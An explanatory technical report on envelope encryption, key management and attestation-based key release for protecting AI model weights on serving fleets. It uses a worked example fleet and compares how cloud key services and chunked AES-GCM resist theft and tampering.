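# Envelope encryption and key release for AI model weights on serving fleets

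## How weights reach serving hosts, and what encryption is meant to prevent

Envelope encryption protects large files with two keys. One key encrypts the files, and a second key, which stays inside a guarded service, encrypts the first key. Companies that run large AI models can use it to protect the files that hold a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies those files unencrypted can run the model. To answer requests from many customers at once, a company loads the same files onto thousands of servers, and each server needs the first key in decrypted form to read them. *Key release* means giving a server that key after a policy check.

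Theft of model weights matters because weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It gave an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for running a model once somebody has the weights. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND judged this harder to keep secret than the weights and thought a thief might infer it from them. By RAND's count, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

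### The route of a weight file

When training ends, the weights are in the training cluster's storage, usually unencrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a provisioning step at this stage in which the model's owner encrypts the finished files. The owner can then keep the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage with less strict protection. The unencrypted originals remain an easier target until someone destroys them.

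The encrypted files then go to an object store, a cloud service such as Amazon S3 or Azure Blob Storage that keeps whole files under names and serves them over the network. A company that serves customers from several regions will usually want a copy in each, because loading from nearby storage is faster and, at least on Amazon's cloud, moving data from storage to a server in the same region is free.

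The file travels from the regional store to a *serving host*, a server with accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) that loads the weights and answers requests. A company's *serving fleet* is all the serving hosts that run its models, across regions. A host can load the file in two ways. The older way copies it to the host's local disk, then reads it into accelerator memory. Microsoft's *Eliminate LLM Cold starts* (2026) compares this with streaming, in which the loader skips the disk and passes the data through the host's main memory to the accelerators. For a model of 232.8 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB), loading from disk took 226 seconds on average over five runs, and streaming took 37 seconds.

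A large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so the loader splits it across several. Red Hat notes that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, loads the weight files entirely into accelerator memory when the process starts and does not keep reading them from storage while it answers requests. The weights must be unencrypted in accelerator memory. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for the scale and speed that serving demands. Every host must therefore decrypt the weights at some point during loading, and where it does so determines who on the host can read them.

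Accelerator memory and main memory lose their contents when a machine stops, and local disks in the cloud often disappear along with the rented server. The last part of the route therefore repeats constantly. Microsoft lists the usual triggers:

- automatic scaling, which adds hosts when traffic rises
- the cloud provider reclaiming a cheap, interruptible server
- a rolling deployment, which eventually touches every copy of the service
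- a restart
- a swap from one model to another on the same host

Restarting a serving program can mean downloading the model's weights again, even if the previous instance on the same machine loaded identical files minutes earlier. AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS* reports that this happened by default in tests on Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across a cluster. For a 203 GiB model, loading took 423 of the 457 seconds of measured start-up time. Streaming the weights with better settings cut loading to about 25 seconds, compared with about 45 seconds for a first load that copied them to local disk first. Google Cloud's *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer* also identifies weight loading as the slowest step of a cold start.

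Operators have strong reasons to load weights quickly, since an accelerator earns nothing while it waits for them. Some ways of speeding up loading change the route the weights take. NVIDIA's *Inference Reference Architecture* describes caches on the host, caches shared by several hosts, and direct transfer of weights between hosts, which avoids having every new host download the same files. A design that protects only the path from the object store to the host will not protect weights that arrive from another host.

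### An example fleet

The later arguments depend on quantities, so this report uses one invented fleet as its example throughout. A company has 1 TB of weights in 200 files of 5 GB each. It runs 5,000 serving hosts in three regions, and every host loads the whole model. Each day the company replaces 500 hosts, chosen at random.

These figures don't come from a real company, though some have a basis in published sources. AWS puts most weight files at 3 to 5 GiB, and RAND describes frontier models as reaching terabytes of storage. The hosts have to be large. The machine in Microsoft's test had eight 80 GB accelerators, and their combined 640 GB could not have held this model.

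Replacement alone causes a full load every 173 seconds on average, which comes to 100,000 file downloads and 500 TB of traffic a day. At the 80 gigabits per second that Microsoft's streaming loader sustained, one host needs at least 100 seconds to load its terabyte. Each new version of the model adds 5,000 loads. The company has to guard three regional sets of encrypted files and 5,000 sets of decrypted weights in accelerator memory.

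### Keys, key services and attestation

Encryption turns readable data, the *plaintext*, into *ciphertext*, which nobody can read without the key. A *symmetric key* is a secret value that both encrypts and decrypts data.

The symmetric key that encrypts the weight files themselves is the *data key*. A *wrapping key* encrypts data keys, and a *wrapped key* is a data key in that encrypted form. AWS, in the documentation of its key service, points out that the wrapped key can safely sit next to the files it opens, because encryption already protects it. (Names vary. AWS calls the wrapping key a "KMS key", while Pattern Labs and Anthropic use "key encryption key" and "data encryption key".)

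A *key management service*, or KMS, holds wrapping keys and unwraps data keys for callers that its policy allows. It usually keeps the wrapping keys in *hardware security modules*, dedicated devices that do the encryption internally and do not export their keys in readable form. The owner of a wrapping key attaches a policy to it. On AWS, this policy can separately set who may manage the key and who may use it.

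AWS states that a wrapping key never leaves its hardware modules unencrypted. A data key has to leave because the KMS does not decrypt a terabyte of weights for the host. Instead, the host sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, receives the plaintext key, and decrypts the weights itself. According to AWS's *Generate data keys*, the service does not store, manage or track data keys. AWS advises users to remove the plaintext key from memory as soon as possible, but the KMS does not enforce this.

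The remaining terms describe the machine that receives the key. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read by normal means. A *confidential VM* is a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that runs on a physical server) inside a TEE. A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of software or configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. *Attestation* is a hardware-signed statement containing measurements of the software and settings a machine started with. In a second reference architecture, for running proprietary models on customers' premises, NVIDIA has the key service verify the attestation before the workload can read the weights.

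### Who might steal the weights, and what they start with

RAND catalogued 38 ways of getting at model weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery to armed break-in. Most of these distinctions don't affect what encryption can prevent. For example, a phishing email and a software flaw can both give a thief control of the same host, and encryption then offers the same protection in either case. It is more useful to sort thieves by which of four things they start with: the ciphertext, the wrapped key, permission to unwrap it, and the plaintext weights.

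A thief who has the plaintext weights needs nothing else. Without the plaintext, the thief needs either all three of the other items or the ciphertext plus an already unwrapped data key. The table assumes that serving hosts have no TEE and that weights are encrypted wherever they are stored on disk.

| Position | Ciphertext | Wrapped key | Permission to unwrap | Plaintext weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
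| Holder of stolen storage credentials | Yes | Yes, if stored beside the files | No | No |
| Cloud or data-centre administrator | Yes | Yes | Not under the policy, though a provider that runs the KMS may be able to bypass it | Within reach, if the administrator can read host memory |
| Attacker with root on one host | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the host's own identity | Yes, in memory |
| Insider with rights over the KMS | No | No | Yes, or the power to grant it | No |
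| Someone with physical access | Yes, on a disk that holds the files | Only if it is on the same disk | No | Only from a running machine |

Envelope encryption is most useful against stolen storage credentials. These often leak: RAND cites a developer who searched every package in the main public library of Python software and found 57 working AWS keys. A thief with credentials for the right storage could download all 200 files of the example fleet but couldn't run the model, because the files are encrypted. The thief could still keep them and wait, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". The files would become readable if an attack on the KMS succeeded, or if advances in code-breaking or quantum computing defeated the encryption. If the stolen credentials belong to a serving host, they may also carry permission to unwrap the data keys, which would let the thief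 decrypt the weights immediately.

Whether encryption protects weights from a cloud administrator is harder to settle, because it depends on how far one trusts the provider. AWS says that only roles and accounts the customer administers can use the customer's wrapping keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are more suspicious. They argue that a provider hosting the KMS has physical and network access to it and could bypass this restriction. They concede that some providers restrict their own operators, and mention that an outside firm reviewed Amazon's claims about its server design, but they note that such controls are hard for outsiders to verify. A company that keeps its files, hosts and KMS with one provider relies on that provider's internal controls as well as on encryption.

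*Root* means full administrative control of an operating system. An attacker who has it on a serving host without a TEE can read the weights out of memory, capture the data key during loading, or use the host's identity to request the key again. Encrypting the weights in storage doesn't stop this attacker, because the host has to be able to decrypt them. The example fleet has 5,000 such hosts, and compromising any one of them is enough to expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a threat model in which the attacker completely controls the host and the storage, but not the TEE. If the TEE works as intended and also covers the accelerators, an attacker with root on the surrounding host gets only the ciphertext and the wrapped key.

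An insider with rights over the KMS has access to the key that a storage thief lacks, but not to the encrypted weights. This separation is valuable while it holds, but it often fails at the top of the organisation, where one account administers both storage and keys. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the company's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in S3 and the wrapping key, edits the policy to allow decryption, and decrypts the weights. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore give themselves the right to decrypt. RAND's requirement to keep all keys in a KMS appears at the second of its five security levels, which RAND says does not cover insiders and leaves them among the biggest risks.

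Someone who steals a disk, or a server that has been without power long enough for its memory to fade, gets only ciphertext. RAND cites a 2007 news report of masked robbers raiding a Chicago data centre, and not for the first time. A running machine, however, holds plaintext in memory. RAND also cites Halderman and colleagues at Princeton, who in 2008 recovered encryption keys from memory chips after cutting the power. This kind of attack takes more skill than stealing a disk, but it needs only one host.

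Rules for releasing keys have no effect on some kinds of theft. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as one route for attackers, which would include an unencrypted backup or a researcher's working copy. It also lists model extraction and distillation, in which an attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct or imitate it.

### Where the views divide

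RAND asks for weight files to be encrypted with keys of at least 128 bits even at its lowest security level, and nobody in this debate argues for leaving them unencrypted. The disagreement is over three questions about what other protections should accompany encryption.

People disagree about which hosts should receive a key. Some think it is enough for a host to prove its identity with credentials from the company. Others would release keys only to hardware and software that have passed attestation, because an attacker with root access to a host also has its credentials. A third group would first work on other defenses, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights or limiting how fast data can leave the building.

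Operators must also decide how long a host may keep the data key. Loading takes minutes at most and serving can go on for days, so a host could erase the key as soon as the weights are loaded. It would then need the KMS at every restart, including restarts during an outage. A host that keeps the key can restart without the KMS, but anyone who has broken into the host can also use the key to decrypt the weights without the KMS.

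The last question is whether the company can revoke a key after releasing it. A KMS can refuse further requests from a suspect host, but it cannot delete a data key that the host already has, or the terabyte of weights already decrypted with that key.

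## How weight files are encrypted and their keys wrapped

The company encrypts the weights on its own machine because a KMS accepts only small inputs. AWS's service accepts at most 4,096 bytes of plaintext per request, according to *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a guide by the security consultancy Trail of Bits. Encrypting the example fleet's terabyte of weights through the service would therefore take 244 million requests. A data key is typically 32 bytes long, so it fits in a single request.

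### Encrypting a file and reading it back

The usual cipher for weight files is AES-GCM. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time with a secret key, and GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) applies AES to longer data. NIST, the US standards institute, specified GCM in *SP 800-38D* (2007). Besides the key and the plaintext, GCM takes a *nonce* and *associated data*. The nonce is a value that must never be used twice with the same key. The associated data is a label that GCM protects against tampering but leaves readable. GCM produces a ciphertext as long as the plaintext, plus an *authentication tag*, a checksum of up to 16 bytes that only someone with the key can compute.

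To encrypt one file, the company's machine goes through four steps:

1. It asks the KMS for a data key. The KMS returns the key K and a wrapped copy, `W = Wrap(KW, K, context)`. Here KW is the wrapping key, and the context is a label that any later request to unwrap W must repeat exactly.
2. It chooses a nonce N and computes `(C, T) = Enc(K, N, P, A)`, where P is the weights, A the associated data, C the ciphertext and T the tag.
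3. It uploads C, T, N and W to the object store.
4. It erases K.

A serving host reverses this:

1. It downloads C, T, N and W, and sends W and the context to the KMS. If the policy allows the request, the KMS returns `K = Unwrap(KW, W, context)`.
2. It computes `Dec(K, N, C, T, A)`. The result is P if the tag is correct, and an error if it isn't.
3. It loads P into accelerator memory.

The tag matters because GCM encrypts by combining the plaintext with a stream of pseudorandom bits. NIST points out that flipping a bit of the ciphertext in this kind of encryption flips the same bit of the plaintext. Without the tag, an attacker who could write to the object store and knew a file's layout could reverse the sign of any weight in it without learning the key.

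### Why large files go in chunks

GCM can encrypt only about 64 GiB in one operation, because it numbers its 16-byte blocks with a 32-bit counter that starts to repeat after 2³² blocks. NIST sets the limit two blocks below that, which Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, calculated as 2³⁶ − 32 bytes after noticing a one-byte error in an internet specification. A company could not encrypt a terabyte in one operation, but each of the example fleet's 5 GB files would fit easily.

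A stronger reason for smaller pieces is that each encryption produces one authentication tag for all its data. A host that decrypts a 5 GB file as a single unit can't check the tag until it has received all 5 GB, so it must either hold the data back until then or load weights that someone may have altered. If the company encrypts the file in chunks, each with its own tag, the host can check and load each chunk as it arrives, spread the work over many processor cores, and fetch again only the chunk that failed.

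With 16 MiB chunks, a 5 GB file makes 298 full chunks and one short one. The 200 files come to 59,800 chunks, and their tags take up 0.96 MB. Storing a 12-byte nonce with each chunk would add 0.72 MB. Apache Iceberg, a format for large data tables, also stores a 12-byte nonce before each encrypted block and a 16-byte tag after it.

Chunking creates a new weakness because each chunk is valid on its own. Someone with write access to storage could swap two chunks or cut off the end of a file, and every remaining tag would still be correct. Tensorizer, a model-weight loader from the cloud company CoreWeave, has this gap. It encrypts weights in chunks of up to 2 MiB under a single key. According to tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption*, the scheme does not protect against reordering or truncation of chunks, and it doesn't authenticate the names and shapes of the weight matrices either. vLLM's *Loading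 models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* lists tensor encryption among the features vLLM supports.

The remedy is to make each chunk's tag depend on the chunk's position. A small open-source encryption tool that Rust Digger catalogues does this by putting the chunk number in the nonce. Its associated data contain a hash of the file's header and a flag that marks the final chunk. If an attacker moves chunk 5 to position 6, the loader decrypts it with the nonce for chunk 6 and gets an error. If the attacker cuts the file short, the last remaining chunk lacks the final-chunk flag. None of this takes extra storage, since the loader can count the chunks.

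### Nonces

NIST calls the uniqueness of nonces almost as important as the secrecy of the key. If two plaintexts are encrypted with the same key and nonce, GCM combines both with the same pseudorandom stream, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂ (⊕ is bitwise exclusive or). An attacker who knows P₁ can then work out P₂. This is a realistic danger for a company that fine-tunes an openly published model, because anyone can download the original. According to NIST, an attacker can probably also use the repeated nonce to recover the secret value behind the tags, and can then forge tags for altered data.

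NIST permits two ways of choosing nonces. The simpler is to draw 96 random bits for each encryption, with a limit of 2³² encryptions per key. The chance of any repeat among n random nonces is about n²/2⁹⁷, or one in 2³³ at the limit. For the example model's 59,800 chunks, it is about 2 in 10²⁰. At 16 MiB per chunk, one key could encrypt 72 petabytes before reaching the limit, or about 72,000 versions of the model.

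The other way is to build the nonce from a fixed part and a counter. NIST suggests 32 bits for the fixed part and 64 for the counter, and for weights these could be the file number and the chunk number. The company then needs a new data key for every version of the model. If it reuses the old key, chunk 12 of file 7 gets the same nonce in both versions, and anyone with both ciphertexts can compute the difference between the old and new weights.

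NIST is revising the AES-GCM standard. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes dropping tags shorter than 96 bits and adding a wider variant with 192-bit nonces, though there was no draft text as of June 2026. Gueron (2025), in *Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)*, proposes a variant that takes random 192-bit nonces and derives a fresh key from part of each one. Both variants would help systems that encrypt vast numbers of small messages. Model weights are split into only tens of thousands of chunks, which is far below the existing limits.

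### One key or many

The company can encrypt the whole model under one data key, or use a separate key for each file or each *tensor* (one array of weights, usually a matrix).

| | Key per model | Key per file | Key per tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of data keys | 1 | 200 in the example fleet | 707 in one 32-billion-parameter model |
| What one leaked data key opens | All the weights | 5 GB | One tensor |
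| Where nonces must not repeat | Across all 59,800 chunks | Within one file | Within one tensor |
| Changing part of the model | Needs unused nonces under the same key | New key for that file | New key for that tensor |

Separate data keys protect a serving fleet less than they appear to in the second row. Every host in the example loads the complete model and so needs all the data keys, and an attacker who controls a host can collect 200 keys about as easily as one. Separate keys limit the damage when hosts load different parts of a model, or when only some customers are allowed to have a fine-tuned component.

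Asking the KMS to unwrap every file key separately would also multiply the calls that each host makes at start-up. A hierarchy avoids this. The company creates a *model key* M and encrypts each file's data key Fᵢ under it:

- `W_M = Wrap(KW, M, context)`, which only the KMS can open
- `Wᵢ = Enc(M, Nᵢ, Fᵢ, Aᵢ)` for each file i from 1 to 200, which anyone with M can open

A host sends W_M to the KMS once, gets M back, and unwraps all 200 file keys in its own memory. The KMS can log or refuse the release of M, but it cannot control which files the host then decrypts. M is therefore as sensitive as a single key for the whole model.

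### CryptoTensors

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Huawei and two Chinese universities, presents a format of the same name that works this way. It extends Safetensors, one of the most common formats for publishing models. A Safetensors file starts with a readable header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, and the weights follow as raw bytes. A loader can read the header and fetch only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file would prevent this, so CryptoTensors encrypts the tensors and leaves the header readable.

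Each tensor gets its own random key, and a master key wraps the tensor keys. Four new fields in the header hold the rest:

- where to find the master key and the key for checking signatures
- for each encrypted tensor, its nonce, tag and wrapped key
- an access policy
- a digital signature over the header

The header stores the nonces and tags, so the encrypted tensors have the same length and position as the originals. An ordinary Safetensors loader can open the file, but the numbers it reads are meaningless.

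A loader that supports encryption first checks the signature. It then evaluates the *local* part of the policy, which may set conditions on the machine, and fetches the master key. The key may be on a remote *key broker*, a service that checks a machine's attestation against a policy before releasing a key. In that case, the loader sends the broker the header and the machine's measurements. The broker also verifies the signature, applies the *remote* part of the policy, and returns the master key. The loader decrypts each tensor when the program first uses it.

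The part of the policy that the broker enforces is stronger than the part the loader checks locally, because an attacker with root on the host can modify the loader to skip its check but can't modify the broker. Carrying the policy inside the file also creates a risk. If the company tightens the policy in a new release but keeps the same master key, the old header still has a valid signature and carries the looser rules. The broker would need its own record of which headers are out of date.

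The readable header also has a drawback, because its list of tensor names and shapes reveals much of the architecture that a thief would need to run the weights. In the documentation for the released CryptoTensors library, one note describes the whole header as encrypted, but the format description on the same page describes it as plain text.

Zhu and colleagues timed the format on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Encryption raised the largest model's loading time in vLLM from 7.6 to 112 seconds. They report an average slowdown of about eight times, but their individual timings give slowdowns of between 6 and 20 times. Once a model had loaded, its speed stayed within 3% of normal.

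Very little of the delay comes from cryptography. In a profile of loading a single 300 MiB tensor, decryption took 0.055 of 0.41 seconds. The program spent nearly all the rest copying data within memory and converting it for Python. In the vLLM test, the largest model loaded at about 0.6 GB per second. At that rate, a host in the example fleet would need 28 minutes to load its terabyte, compared with a minimum of 100 seconds unencrypted. Tensorizer shows that encryption doesn't have to make loading this slow. Its documentation reports 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores, more than three times the rate at which Microsoft's streaming loader received data, and decryption can run during the download. The CryptoTensors library has since added a second version of its format, with 2 MiB chunks, and a way to pass decrypted data to Python without the extra copy.

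Zhu and colleagues also suggest encrypting only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random tenth of them added about 5% to the time needed to save a file, but they did not test how much a thief could do with the other nine-tenths. A model that a company trained from scratch has no obvious part to leave unencrypted.

### Swapped files

An attacker can replace a whole model version as well as reorder its chunks. Suppose an attacker with write access to the object store finds versions 11 and 12 of the example model, whose data keys are wrapped under the same wrapping key. The attacker replaces the files and wrapped key of version 12 with those of version 11. A new host unwraps the key, finds every tag correct, and starts serving the old model. No weights are stolen, but the company may have withdrawn version 11 because it was unsafe. Trail of Bits describe this kind of swap for enclaves that keep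 encrypted data in outside storage, and the same reasoning applies to serving hosts.

Labels prevent a host from loading the wrong version if they are in both the wrapped key's context and each chunk's associated data. The context should include the model and version. The associated data should include these too, along with the file's index, the chunk's index and whether the chunk is the last. If a host loading version 12 then sends "version 12" to the KMS with a key wrapped for version 11, the KMS returns an error. If both versions share a data key, the request succeeds, but the first chunk fails to decrypt.

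This works only if the host gets the labels from a source the attacker can't modify, such as the signed configuration that specifies which model to run. If the host reads the version number from the downloaded file, an attacker can replace the number along with the weights.

Trail of Bits describe two more ways to achieve the same result. First, an attacker who has permission to create data keys under the company's wrapping key can create one with any context, use it to encrypt different weights, and upload both. Serving hosts only need permission to unwrap keys, so the company can limit key creation to the machine that encrypts new models. Second, a data key wrapped by AWS includes an unprotected record of which wrapping key was used. If a host doesn't specify the wrapping key it expects, an attacker can supply a data key wrapped under a key in their own AWS account. Trail of Bits advise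 building the wrapping key's full identifier into the software and checking that the reply contains the same identifier.

The last variant depends on *key commitment*, the property that a ciphertext opens under only one key. AES-GCM lacks this property. Its tag is a simple algebraic function of the ciphertext blocks, so someone who knows two keys can choose all but one of the blocks and solve an equation for the remaining one, making the same ciphertext and tag valid under both keys. An insider could in principle publish a file that passes review under one key, then send serving hosts the other key, which decrypts the file to something else.

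Trail of Bits considers such attacks unlikely but thinks an audit should cover them. The danger looks small for weights, since a given block will almost never decrypt to sensible numbers under both keys, and a file that opened as two working models would need room for both. The company can also prevent the attacks with little extra work by storing a cryptographic hash derived from the data key next to the wrapped key, which the host can check before it decrypts anything. Gueron's variant of GCM can produce such a value. IETF's *SAFE* (2026), a draft encrypted file format, places one at the start of each file, before blocks that a program can decrypt independently.

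### Who published the weights

A correct tag proves that whoever encrypted the file had the data key. It doesn't prove that the publisher encrypted it, because in the example fleet 5,000 serving hosts also receive the key. An attacker who takes the key from one host and can write to the object store can encrypt altered weights that every other host will accept.

A digital signature avoids this because the company signs with a private key and gives the hosts only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The company needs the private key only when it releases a new model, so it can keep that key away from the serving fleet. A signature doesn't keep the weights secret, so a company that wants both protections must also encrypt them. The design in Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) encrypts and signs the weights before publication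 and ships them as encrypted container images, the standard packages for cloud software.

CryptoTensors signs the header, which contains every tensor's tag but, in the published design, no separate hash of the encrypted weights. NIST notes that the function behind GCM's tags is not, on its own, a cryptographic hash. Someone who knows a tensor's key can change the ciphertext and then adjust one block to keep the same tag, so the signed header still matches. The signature is sound against an attacker who has no keys, which is the case CryptoTensors assumes. A serving fleet also has to consider an attacker who has broken into one host, so the company should sign an ordinary cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, of each encrypted file, together with the model's name and version.

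## The case for releasing keys to authenticated hosts through a key management service

The easiest way to decide which hosts receive a data key is to use the identities the cloud provider already gives them. A new host proves that it belongs to the serving fleet, the KMS checks that the fleet may use the wrapping key, and the host gets the data key. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all sell the parts for this design, and a company that serves models from their clouds probably uses most of those parts already.

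Supporters of this design argue that it makes leaked storage credentials useless on their own and records each key release, without requiring a company to buy special hardware. They don't need to claim that it stops every thief.

### One release, step by step

Suppose the example company starts a replacement host that needs version 12 of the model, whose wrapped key is W.

1. The host obtains an identity. On AWS, the company launches the server with a *role*, a named identity with its own permissions, and software on the server receives temporary credentials for that role. Nobody has to store a password on the machine.
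2. The host sends the KMS a Decrypt request containing W and the context, such as "model A, version 12". It signs the request with the temporary credentials.
3. The KMS checks the signature and reads from W which wrapping key it needs.
4. The KMS checks whether the company's rules allow the request. On AWS, these are the *key policy*, which belongs to the wrapping key; the role's own policies; and any *grants*, which delegate the use of one key without changing its policy.
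5. A hardware security module unwraps the data key.
6. The KMS returns the data key to the host over TLS, the protocol that also encrypts web traffic.

AWS's *Decrypt* describes the fifth step in more detail. The service keeps each wrapping key in an encrypted form, E, and sends E, W and the context to the module. The module then computes:

- `KW = Dec(D, E)`, where D is a key that the module holds
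- `K' = Derive(KW, N)`, where N is a nonce inside W
- `K = Dec(K', W, context)`

The last calculation includes the context, which is why a wrong version label causes an error.

On Kubernetes, the company can give the identity to a program instead of a whole server. Kubernetes runs programs in *pods*, groups of one or more containers, and each pod has a *service account*. The pod presents a short-lived token for that account, and the cloud provider exchanges the token for temporary credentials. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, defines short-lived certificates and tokens that also work outside a single cloud. A company that rents hosts from several providers, or owns some, can use these to identify all its hosts the same way.

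The other providers differ mainly in who creates the data key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* advises customers to generate data keys on their own machines and send them to Google's key service only for wrapping. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial*, Azure's storage library generates the data key and wraps it using a key in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key service.

### What the key service can check

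A valid signature proves that the caller has current credentials for the serving role. The KMS can also check the context and the wrapping key that the caller asks for. Trail of Bits notes that an AWS key policy can also require requests to come from a particular private network, which makes the use of stolen credentials easier to detect.

The KMS can't check which program made the request. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* points out that a server's role authorises every application on that server. A log collector or malware can therefore sign the same request as the model loader. Giving the identity to a pod instead of the whole server narrows access, because other pods on the host then have different credentials or none.

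Using pod identities means the company also has to trust the control plane, the software that manages the cluster. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that ordinary Kubernetes key release relies on the control plane to give each pod the right identity, and that a pod given the wrong one can fetch secrets meant for another. Confidential AI sells an alternative, but its description of the ordinary design is fair. Someone who controls the cluster can start a pod under the serving program's account, and the KMS cannot independently detect this.

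### Two permissions and a log

Stealing the weights from storage requires permission both to read the files and to use the wrapping key. AWS demonstrates this with one server and one *bucket*, a named container for files in S3. The server's role starts with both permissions and can download a file. AWS then removes the role from the key policy but leaves its storage permissions unchanged, and the same download fails.

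AWS justifies this split as a protection against human error. If the storage team opens a bucket to the wrong users, those users still can't read the files, because a different team controls the key.

The same AWS post appears to illustrate this by accident. It gives the storage administrators full rights over S3, then adds a rule to stop them reading the files. As printed, the rule has no effect because it lists only the bucket, while S3 checks a read against the name of the individual file. The administrators still can't read the encrypted files because their role has no permission to use the key.

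The design also lets a company audit key releases. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, can record each Decrypt request with its context, so a company that puts the model and version in the context can see which model's key it released. If each host in the example fleet unwraps a single model key when it starts, replacement hosts produce 500 log entries a day. The company can compare these entries with its own list of hosts started that day. An unmatched entry might only mean that a serving program restarted, but it gives the security team a specific event to investigate.

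This matching can't detect an attacker who waits on a host until the loader requests the key and then copies the key from memory, because that theft produces no additional request.

### Who decrypts: the storage service or the host

In the release described above, the host decrypts the weights, which is called *client-side encryption*. Cloud providers also offer *server-side encryption*, in which the storage service decrypts the file and sends the weights to the host over TLS. The host never handles a data key, so the company doesn't have to change its loader.

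The protection from server-side encryption depends on whose permission the key service checks. S3 has encrypted all new files by default since January 2023, using keys it manages. Anyone with permission to read the bucket gets the decrypted file, so the default doesn't protect against stolen storage credentials. If the company instead chooses its own wrapping key in the KMS, the reader also needs permission to decrypt with that key.

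Azure works differently even when the customer supplies the wrapping key. According to Microsoft, the storage service unwraps the key using the storage account's identity, so the key service checks that account's permission rather than the reader's. A thief with valid credentials for reading the storage would receive plaintext. The company would need client-side encryption to make the key a separate barrier.

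With client-side encryption, the storage service plays no part in decryption. AWS's *Protecting data by using client-side encryption* states that S3 can't detect that such files are encrypted. The table compares client-side encryption with server-side encryption on S3 under the company's own wrapping key, for each attacker from the first section. It lists the two kinds of stolen disk separately.

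| Attacker | S3 decrypts | The host decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of stolen storage credentials, with no rights to the key | Gets an error | Gets ciphertext and the wrapped key |
| Administrator inside the storage service | May reach the data key and the plaintext | Gets ciphertext and the wrapped key |
| Attacker with root on a serving host | Gets the weights | Gets the weights |
| Insider with rights over the KMS but no access to files | Gets no files | Gets no files |
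| Thief with a disk from the object store | Gets ciphertext | Gets ciphertext |
| Thief with a disk from a serving host | Gets the weights if the loader saved them there, unless the host encrypts its disk | Gets ciphertext if the loader saves only encrypted files |

S3 has the advantage in the first row because, according to AWS, it returns either the decrypted file or an error, never the ciphertext. This prevents the "harvest now, decrypt later" approach, which client-side encryption alone allows.

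Client-side encryption protects the weights better than S3's own encryption once the files leave the object store. S3 decrypts a file before sending it, so any cache between the store and the host contains readable weights unless someone encrypts them again. The same is true when one host passes its copy to another. Files that the company encrypted itself stay unreadable through caching and transfer until a host with the data key decrypts them.

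Client-side encryption keeps the customer's files hidden from AWS's storage service, but AWS also claims that it never exposes them to any third party, including AWS. If the company uses AWS's KMS, the data key passes through AWS's systems, and if it rents its hosts from AWS, the decrypted weights are in the memory of AWS's machines. AWS says it designed its key stores so that even its own operators can't read the keys in them, but this covers only the wrapping keys. According to AWS, the hardware module returns the data key to an ordinary KMS server, which then sends it to the caller.

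The logs differ too. With server-side encryption, S3 normally makes a KMS request for each file, so the example fleet's replacement hosts would cause at least 100,000 requests a day. AWS offers *bucket keys* to reduce the number of requests. S3 keeps one key for the bucket for a limited time and uses it to handle individual files' data keys, which can cut KMS request costs by up to 99 percent. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* warns that the log then has fewer entries, and that they are for the bucket instead of the file.

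AWS adds that S3 fetches a bucket key at least once for each requester, but callers count as different requesters only if their roles, accounts or scoping policies differ. The hosts of a serving fleet normally share a role, so hundreds of them could start without each leaving an entry in the KMS log, and the company could no longer match releases to hosts. If the company instead uses client-side encryption with one model key, the hosts make few requests and the log still records each host's call.

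With client-side encryption, the company can also let the machine that uploads new models create data keys but not unwrap them. Someone who breaks into that machine after a release then can't use its permissions to decrypt earlier versions. Restricting permissions this way is harder with server-side encryption on S3, because AWS also requires permission to decrypt for multipart uploads, the usual method for large files.

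The company can also combine the two by encrypting the weights before upload and having S3 encrypt the result again under another of the company's wrapping keys. A thief with only storage credentials then gets an error, and an administrator inside the storage service finds only ciphertext. Each file must be decrypted twice, but S3 does one of the decryptions.

### Wrapping keys in three regions

The example fleet runs in three regions, and hosts in all of them need to unwrap the same data key. On AWS, the company can use a separate wrapping key in each region or a *multi-Region key*.

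With separate keys, the company generates the data key once, has the KMS in each region wrap it, and stores the three wrapped copies with the files. The encrypted weights are identical in every region. With a multi-Region key, the KMS copies the wrapping key into the regions the company selects. One wrapped copy then works in all of them, and a host can unwrap it without contacting another region.

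AWS recommends separate keys for most purposes but suggests multi-Region keys for client-side encryption across several regions, which is what a serving fleet does. AWS notes that separate keys provide isolation because only one key can decrypt each ciphertext, whereas any copy of a multi-Region key can decrypt data encrypted with another copy.

This isolation does little to protect model weights. All three wrapped copies contain the same data key, so permission to use any one wrapping key is enough to get it. The company could encrypt the model under a different data key in each region, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights and would attack the weakest region. For this fleet, the choice between separate and multi-Region keys affects outages and administration more than the risk of theft.

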